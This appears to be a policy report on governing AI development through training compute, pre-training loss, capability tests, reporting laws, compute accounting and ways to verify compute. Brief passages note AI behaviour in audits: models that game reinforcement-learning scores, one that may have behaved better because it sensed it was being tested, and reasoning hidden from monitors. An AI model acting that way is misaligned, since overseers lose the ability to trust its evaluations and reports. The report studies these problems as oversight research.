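Defenders of thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, reply that compute is only a first filter for closer testing. This answers well the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because testing can clear them, but it answers less well the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones, because models below the threshold are not tested. To set a reliable filter, a regulator would need to know the least training compute that has produced a worrying model. Anthropic could supply that figure for its own models, but its disclosure gave only an upper limit for most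 of them.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it would only work temporarily. 机器之心 reported that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The extra work for regulators might be manageable, because in Kumar and Manning's median forecast a threshold ten times lower covers only about twice as many models by the end of 2028. But at a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut would be offset in about 15 months, and regulators would have to lower the threshold again.

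A law can also add a test based on how much a developer spends. Anthropic would meet almost any such test, even if each of its training runs were small. This fits Kaplan's point that compute still matters greatly for research as a whole. A spending test would exempt a university that trains one fairly large model.

Combining a spending threshold with a low compute threshold would exclude many of the models that pose little risk. But it would also exempt a small company that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability two years after the leaders, which is close to the case that California's legislators had in mind. The combination would therefore identify companies at the frontier reasonably well but the companies that follow them poorly.

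### Pre-training loss as a substitute

If compute predicts capability mainly by predicting loss, a regulator could ask for the loss directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes something like this. It calls for developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

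Loss is an attractive measure because it sums up broad ability in one number and can still distinguish between models that answer nearly every benchmark question correctly. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Loss reflects algorithmic progress too, since a more efficient training method lowers it even when compute stays the same.

A limit could start to matter soon. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November is at 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, it would fall from 0.732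 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, and the companies' own figures show how much that leaves out:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
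| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In more recent data, METR found no acceleration in capability scores to match the much faster fall in OpenAI's loss, and researchers disagree about what that means, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

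Kaplan's next concern is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than necessary. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point, arguing that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text and so have a high loss. Compute is harder to manipulate in this way.

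He also fears that a limit on loss would push developers to train smaller base models and make up the difference with very intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase high scores in ways nobody intended. As preliminary evidence that stronger base models behave better, he published scores from automated audits of four models that went through later training together. The audits scored misaligned behaviour on a scale where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

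Kaplan admits that the evidence is thin, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for the audit. OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so nobody can check it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitoring models to get stronger too. A limit on total compute would not favour one kind of training so plainly, because reinforcement learning counts towards it, but developers would still gain by moving compute to wherever it adds the most capability.

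Comparing loss across companies is also difficult, as Pachocki acknowledged. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, while Anthropic uses different data. Their models also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, whose negative logarithm is 120. If one model divides the passage into 120 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other divides it into 160, its loss per token is 0.75, though it predicted the text no better.

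Dividing by the number of characters would fix that, but the companies would still need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on. They would also have to choose a limit without knowing how low the loss can go, or what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other proposals for slowing AI development, and that it could be part of a larger set of measures.

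### Testing capability directly

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of finished models, including combined benchmark scores such as the ECI and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A developer would find it hard to lower its ECI score on purpose, because it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. Unlike compute or loss, these measurements also reflect whatever reinforcement learning has added.

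The main disadvantage of capability tests is timing, because they need a finished model, and outsiders may have to wait until the developer releases it. By September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, and by November it had one that scored 186.3 and was already in use inside the company. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A public test of Fable 5.2 would have missed a gain larger than the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

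Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to employees', to test unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested that developers wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to leave time for tests.

Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Anthropic had proposed similar measures in September, along with figures on how a company divides its compute. Those figures would cover the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that Kaplan says now use so much compute, whether or not any single run passes 10^26 FLOP.

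## Who reports training compute, and to whom

An employee of the developer calculates training compute from the company's own logs. Scheduling software records how many chips each job used and for how long, and the training code counts the tokens. No government does this calculation itself. Some laws require the developer to send the total to an official, while others only require the developer to compare it with a threshold to find out whether the law applies, in which case the number may never leave the company. The two kinds of law are easy to confuse because both contain a figure such as 10^26 FLOP.

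### The US reporting duty that lapsed

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to notify the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the order told the Commerce Department to use its powers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

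The US Commerce Department briefly collected such reports through a mandatory survey. It had the first answers from major AI developers and cloud companies by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The department then proposed quarterly reporting. According to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a summary by the AI law database AGORA, companies would notify the department each quarter if they were training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, and otherwise affirm that they had nothing to report.

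The notifications would have covered plans for the next six months, so officials would have heard about most large runs before they started. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the subjects included development activities, cybersecurity measures and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Compute would have determined which companies had to report, but most of the report would have covered other subjects. Officials could not normally have published the answers, because the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information.

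For clusters, the threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The cluster reports would therefore have shown who could do a reportable training run within a month, whether or not they had announced one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised its proposal. No final rule seems to have followed.

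### The EU's two-week notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

The second part matters most in practice. The developer in the earlier worked example, which has booked 16,000 chips for 45 days, knows from its plan that the model will exceed the threshold, and one of the Act's recitals makes this point. The model would pass 10^25 FLOP on the nineteenth day. If the developer could wait until then and take the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the run would be almost three-quarters complete before the Commission heard about the model.

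The notification has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, so the regulator receives the compute estimate itself. The provider may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept those arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider doesn't need permission to start or continue training.

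The public learns less about training compute than the Commission does. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A reader could infer that a listed model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but not how much more. The inference is uncertain because the Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds.

Providers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP do not have to notify the Commission, but they must keep technical documentation that includes the compute and time used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Many open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

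### State laws that use the number without collecting it

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but don't require those developers to report how much they used. Illinois appears to follow the same general model.

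California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The reports cover matters such as intended uses and risk assessments, but don't have to include training compute. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

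Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so SB 53 presumably doesn't treat them as frontier models, but Anthropic doesn't have to say which models fall below that threshold. It publishes safety reports on its models whether or not the law treats them as frontier models, so a report doesn't show that a model is covered. An official who wanted to know whether the law covered a particular model would have to ask the company or rely on an outside estimate of its training compute, and those estimates have often been too high.

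| Law | Threshold | Does an official receive the compute figure? | What follows above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposal of 2024 (order revoked, proposal not finalised) | 10^26 FLOP | Notice of runs above the threshold, with details on request | Questions about development, testing and security |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, within two weeks | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
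| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No | Published framework and model reports, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | No | Published safety framework, incident reports |

If a law sets a compute threshold without requiring developers to report their compute, the state doesn't have to store a number that companies regard as sensitive, and a developer far above the threshold doesn't need a precise total. This works less well for a developer near the threshold, which decides in private whether the law applies. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a bill introduced in December 2026, AB 1, would lower California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place independent evaluators inside the companies. More models would clearly exceed the lower threshold, though others would then be close to it.

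### What cloud providers already know

Many developers rent chips, and the company that rents them out has its own record of the training run because it has to bill the customer. Its billing system normally contains the account holder, the payment details, the type and number of chips, the location and the hours, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on training compute.

An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour with 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, it would take about 69 million. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed and lowers the minimum to about 14 million chip-hours. A customer who has rented less than that cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP on those chips. A cloud company could search its invoices for customers above 14 million chip-hours without inspecting anyone's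 work, and it would find only a few.

A cloud provider cannot tell from its invoices whether a customer is training models or using the chips for something else. A customer can also divide a project between providers, each of which sees only part of it. A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, has no outside provider to report on it.

Billing records may also fail to identify who is using the chips, because a company can rent them through a subsidiary or a reseller and never deal with the provider directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The cloud companies would have collected names, addresses, payment sources, contact details and IP addresses, and required their foreign resellers to do the same. They would also have told the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that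 could help with cyberattacks. The department did not finalise the proposal before Biden left office.

The September 2024 proposal would also have required cloud companies to report their large computing clusters. Together, the two would have given officials the names of foreign customers training large models and a list of places where such training could happen. Neither would have given officials an American developer's total training compute unless the developer reported it.

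### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US government turned to cloud computing again in November 2026, this time because of a gap in its export rules. The rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of that gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November.

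Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new licence duty, which applies worldwide. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing capacity to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Operators also need a licence if they import the chips for another purpose and later start providing that much capacity to such companies.

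"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is just under the EU's threshold, although the American rule applies to the chips' capacity, whatever they compute. The American threshold is also less than a hundredth of the cluster size in the 2024 proposal, which was meant to find the largest training runs, not to deny chips to a rival country.

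An operator with customers in this group must find out where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and add up the capacity it provides to these customers. It can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between sites that are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity for these customers from the rest. Data centres that already provided significant capacity to such companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, or until 17 February 2027.

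The licence duty gives data centres a strong reason to identify their customers, which the 2024 proposal would have required directly. The duty doesn't require them to report how much compute anyone uses for training. An American developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in a rented data centre without triggering the duty, while a Chinese bank that rented 800 H100s to detect fraud would trigger it.

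The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government had already stopped enforcing. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the Diffusion Rule controlled exports of a model's weights if the model's training compute exceeded a threshold. The repeal removed another use of training compute from federal law, even as the government extended its control over chips.

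### From single models to whole companies

A company-wide compute account records all the compute a developer uses in a period, divided by purpose, so nobody has to assign it to particular models.

Outsiders can already use financial figures to estimate roughly how a developer divides its compute between research and serving customers. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research and training took about 60% of the two combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, presents a tool that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). But no financial report shows how the research budget is split between making models safer and making them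 more capable, so that information has to come from the company.

Anthropic published a first figure that month. It chose to measure compute partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used for the part of that work led by AI systems. Anthropic calls both figures conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). They exclude work that improves both safety and capability, and compute for classifiers that screen for misuse. Anthropic also said that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily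 mean a small effort.

How a company counts mixed work could change the result a great deal. If it uses 6 units out of 100 purely for safety and 20 for work that serves both aims, it can accurately report 6% or 26%, depending on its stated definition. A figure like Anthropic's is therefore most useful for following one company over time, provided that it keeps the same definition. Comparing companies would require a common one. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed summary by Park Jeonghwan on a Korean developers' forum, says that outside verification would need published category definitions and a repeat of the automatic classification on a random sample of the work.

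A single week is also short compared with training runs, which last for months. A company that had just finished a run would report very different figures from a company in the middle of one. Percentages also don't show the size of the budget. A developer whose safety share falls from 6% to 4% while its research compute triples has doubled the compute it uses for safety.

### How a company-wide account would work

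*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the fullest design for such a record. It proposes that a company log every job on its chips in one database, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would list the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For a research job, the entry would also link to the code and data, to any agents or further jobs it started, and to the agent that launched it if no person did. When a customer uses a model, the entry would list the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the text. It would normally include the text too, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

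The links between jobs exist because AI agents now start much of the work. An agent might begin as a coding assistant, launch fifty training experiments and then summarise the results. Without the links, the agent's own computation would look like ordinary office use, even though it was part of the research.

The company would next convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours. If it did so by peak speed, an hour on the older A100 would count as about 0.3 H100-hours. It would then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Dean and Larsen put any job that improves capabilities in the first group, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic likewise kept mixed work out of its safety figure. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define, but think this matters little as long as a company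 can't put work that greatly improves capabilities in the second group.

Last, the company would estimate its idle capacity, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use. The total needs to include these because chips missing from every category could be used for anything.

In an invented example of a finished account of a company's compute, capabilities research takes 64% and other research 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% goes to customer conversations that the company later uses for training, so it counts as both serving customers and capabilities work. Safeguard classifiers take 4%, and idle chips account for 7%. A regulator who saw only the compute used to train the company's latest model would know about only part of the 64%.

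Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the account every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked it. It would include an estimate of the error, the rates used to convert between chips, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled, so hiding a big training run under a harmless label would be risky.

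One proposal is for developers to publish an account of their training compute where a false statement has consequences. The account would first go in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, because the law penalises materially false statements about how a company follows its framework. It would later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Using SB 53 would attach some liability to the account before any legislature had voted to require one, but companies would have to agree to include it.

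Dean and Larsen want the account to inform the public and to support an agreement to slow AI development, in which companies would move compute from capabilities research to other uses. In their second example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. The log and the categories stay the same, but under such an agreement a company would have a reason to disguise its capabilities research as something else.

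### SB 27 and the step from reporting to limiting

California may try to make such a limit compulsory. On 7 December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, examine it in detail in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

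The cap would apply to any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 was about four times the spending threshold. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill is aimed at five companies.

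These developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, as described in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The reports would also cover their models' capabilities and the results of employee surveys, including how much AI speeds up employees' work.

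Without the cap, the reports would only be a form of monitoring. A company that used 66% of its compute for research would publish that number and carry on. Once the cap starts, which is due to happen on 1 April 2027, the same accurate report could be evidence of a violation, though the bill doesn't yet say what percentage the cap will be. The cap is a bigger change than lowering a compute threshold, because a developer that passes 10^25 FLOP in the EU takes on new duties but can keep training, whereas a developer above the cap would have to change how it uses its chips.

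A cap on the share of compute used for research wouldn't necessarily force a company to do less research. Suppose the cap is 20% and a company uses 66 of its 100 units of compute for research. It could cut research to 20 units, or keep all 66 and expand its other uses until the total reached 330. You found that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. A company whose total compute grew that fast could reach 330 units in about ten months, if it could find enough customers to use the new chips. The cap therefore slows research most sharply at the start, unless the state keeps lowering it.

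Under the bill, starting in July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI development in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. It would then use the monthly accounts both to enforce the current limit and to set the next one.

A second limit would bar a developer from using a new model to automate frontier research for some time after the model's weights last changed. The bill also leaves the length of this period blank. During it, the developer could still train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. A company's total compute would not show whether it had obeyed, but a log like Dean and Larsen's could, because it records which model did each internal task and which research jobs that task launched.

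Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which Lifland and colleagues consider the bill's main weakness. A company could do its research with smaller models, and they think methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform an older one that the delay would allow. The exemption might also weaken the spending test, which they read as counting only research on models above 10^25 FLOP toward the $1 billion. A company might therefore escape the cap altogether by moving enough of its spending to smaller models. Startups could also do research with a large developer's newest model without any delay and without adding to the developer's total, and the developer might then get the results.

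The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them, which gives companies some control over the share they report. Suppose a developer uses half of its identical chips for research and half for customers. If the research chips run at 20% utilisation and the others at 40%, research takes half of the chip-hours but only a third of the operations. A 40% cap on research would allow this split if measured by operations, but forbid it if measured by chip-hours. Dean and Larsen's chip-hours would avoid this problem, but would need agreed conversion rates for different chips.

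California's attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and seek fines for each day it continued. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, and this percentage is blank too. A million dollars a day would hardly matter to a company like Anthropic, which spent almost $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But 0.1% of annual revenue, charged every day for a year, would add up to more than a third of that revenue.

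Congress could stop the bill from taking effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a discussion draft of a federal law would override state rules on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced the draft.

Even if SB 27 passes unchanged, its cap would take effect 18 months before anyone had to check the accounts behind it. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill requires independent verification only from 1 October 2028 and gives the regulator no power to audit companies in the meantime. The state would therefore be enforcing the cap with figures that only the developers had checked.

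## How a compute report can be checked without changing the chips

Without changing the chips, a regulator can check a developer's compute report by comparing it with other records and with what happens inside the data centre. These checks range from reading invoices, which barely involves the developer, to repeating part of the developer's training on a separate machine.

Most research on these checks concerns treaties between rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. A government checking a company on its own territory has an easier job, because it can demand documents, question staff and fine the company for lying. In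 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that most verification technology still needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often replace it.

### Chip purchases and cloud bills

The least intrusive check uses records that other companies also hold. Cloud bills give an upper limit on the computing a developer could have done with rented chips, and chip makers' sales records give one for the chips it owns. For example, a developer with 20,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 can do at most 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month using 16-bit numbers. A reported run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for that month would be plausible because it implies 39% utilisation. But a run half that size would also be plausible and would produce the same invoices.

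Purchase records are more useful for finding capacity that a company hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks, such as following random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. A company could also spread training over many small sites. To counter this, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends a chip registry that verifies locations, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections, and a cluster registration threshold based on memory as well as speed.

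### Company logs and compute accounting

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests sending auditors into AI companies. The auditors could add up the chip-hours recorded in the job logs that companies already keep, or in fuller logs such as those Dean and Larsen propose.

The aim is to show that nothing is missing, which takes more than confirming the entries that are there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some threshold. It would have to show that none of its declared workloads was part of such a run, and that together they account for the whole capacity of its data centres. This is compute accounting. For the 20,000 chips above, a month's account might look like this:

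| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training a declared model | 7.2 million |
| Serving customers | 4.3 million |
| Experiments | 1.5 million |
| Idle time and repairs | 0.7 million |
| Unexplained | 0.7 million |
| Total capacity (20,000 chips × 720 hours) | 14.4 million |

At 40% utilisation, the declared model took about 10^25 FLOP. The largest run that could fit in the unexplained hours is:

700,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

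The month's unexplained remainder of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so the account rules out an undeclared run above the threshold in that month. It doesn't rule one out over a year, because twelve such remainders add up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Auditors would have to carry the remainder forward from month to month.

Auditors would also have to test the other entries. If half of the hours logged as serving customers were really spent on training, they would be enough for a run of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what fits in the unexplained hours. An entry can also describe the job accurately but overstate the time it took. If the declared model had trained at 50% utilisation instead of 40%, it would have needed 1.4 million fewer chip-hours. An auditor therefore needs to know how fast a job should have run on that hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

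A given percentage error matters more at larger companies. Dean and Larsen consider their basic scheme too weak for an agreement to slow AI development, but think more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In the example, 6% of capacity is enough for a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. For a company with a million such chips, it would be enough for 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, six times the EU's threshold.

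Staff are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and neither needs new technology. Both work less well if the few people who know about a hidden run are loyal to the company.

### Total electricity use

Every calculation takes energy, so an electricity meter provides evidence that doesn't come from the company's own software. Comparing a data centre's consumption with what its declared work should have used gives only weak evidence, however, because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that one operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy varied by a factor of two. The same meter reading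 could therefore come from many low-energy operations or far fewer high-energy ones.

Even if the inspector knows the number format of the declared work, an energy meter reading could fail to rule out undeclared computing worth up to 116% of the chip's capacity over the same period. This calculated limit can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. The limit assumes the worst case on every point at once, but in a test on a real chip, undeclared work worth 41% of capacity did not raise the total energy above what honest work could explain.

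Inspectors could lower the upper limit to 34% by running the declared work on their own chips and measuring the energy it takes, but only if they knew the clock speed of the company's chips. No deployable method can yet establish that speed, and without it the limit stays near 100%. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power bring the limit down to about 6%. Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and don't extend the result to whole data centres. If the 34% limit applied to the cluster in the example, it would leave room for 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP a month, far more than the log audit did.

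### The October 2026 study of training rhythms

A meter is much better at detecting the rhythm of a large training run. All the chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and calculate again, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve customers have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the training rhythm.

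The main result comes from a simulation, because no power measurements from a real facility were available. In the simulated data centre, one large training run accounted for 90% of the workloads' peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. A comparison simulation of the same data centre replaced the large run with customer requests.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. A test for one fixed frequency therefore soon stops detecting it. The researchers used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and, in each piece, measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies. It then searches for the path from piece to piece that stays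 on the strongest frequencies with the fewest jumps. A smooth path can follow training because the frequency changes gradually. Customer requests produce scattered peaks, so a path connecting them must jump, which lowers its score. The method reports training if the best path scores above a set threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without the large run caused a false alarm. When the operator didn't try to hide the run, the method detected every run at moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift they tested. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% at moderate drift.

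Two power readings a second were enough for detection, as long as each averaged the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. A meter that filters out rapid changes before it takes a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day, an honest operator would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore also combined the results from a whole day, with a target of one false alarm per thousand days.

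They then tested eight ways to conceal training, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of these settings, the method still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute periods. The most effective of the 46 settings hid training in 55% of periods, and a variant tested separately hid it in 73%. Neither slowed the chips down, but both made training less efficient. In experiments with a small language model, reaching the same loss took 267% more compute with that setting and 93% more with the variant.

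The method detected every run that used the first technique within six hours. Over a full day, it detected 87% of the runs that used the variant, and nearly all the others would have gone undetected however long the inspector watched. If the 93% penalty holds for large models, which the study didn't test, hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would add about $65 million to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for such a run in 2024. The extra cost might deter a company, but probably not a government that badly wanted the model.

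The simulation of customer requests is the least certain part, because the researchers designed it themselves and haven't compared it with measured data. If real customer traffic is more rhythmic than they assumed, there will be more false alarms. Some legitimate work is rhythmic, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

The method also can't measure the size of a run, so it is best suited to a data centre whose operator says it does no large training. If a developer has declared a run, an alarm would only confirm that some training is going on, and the inspector would learn little about whether the reported total is right.

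### Sensors closer to the chip

Measuring at the chip gives more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded about 23 hours of activity. The software learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything different, so it doesn't need examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

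The check depends on an honest recording of every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and show no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made. The recordings would also have to be made on several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and a company that serves many models would have far more kinds of work to record.

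### Recording traffic into and out of a cluster

Logs are more convincing if the company can't rewrite them later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for all the data connections between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data passing through, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal what they are. The inspector receives only the hashes. The company stores the data and can't alter them later without creating a mismatch with the hashes.

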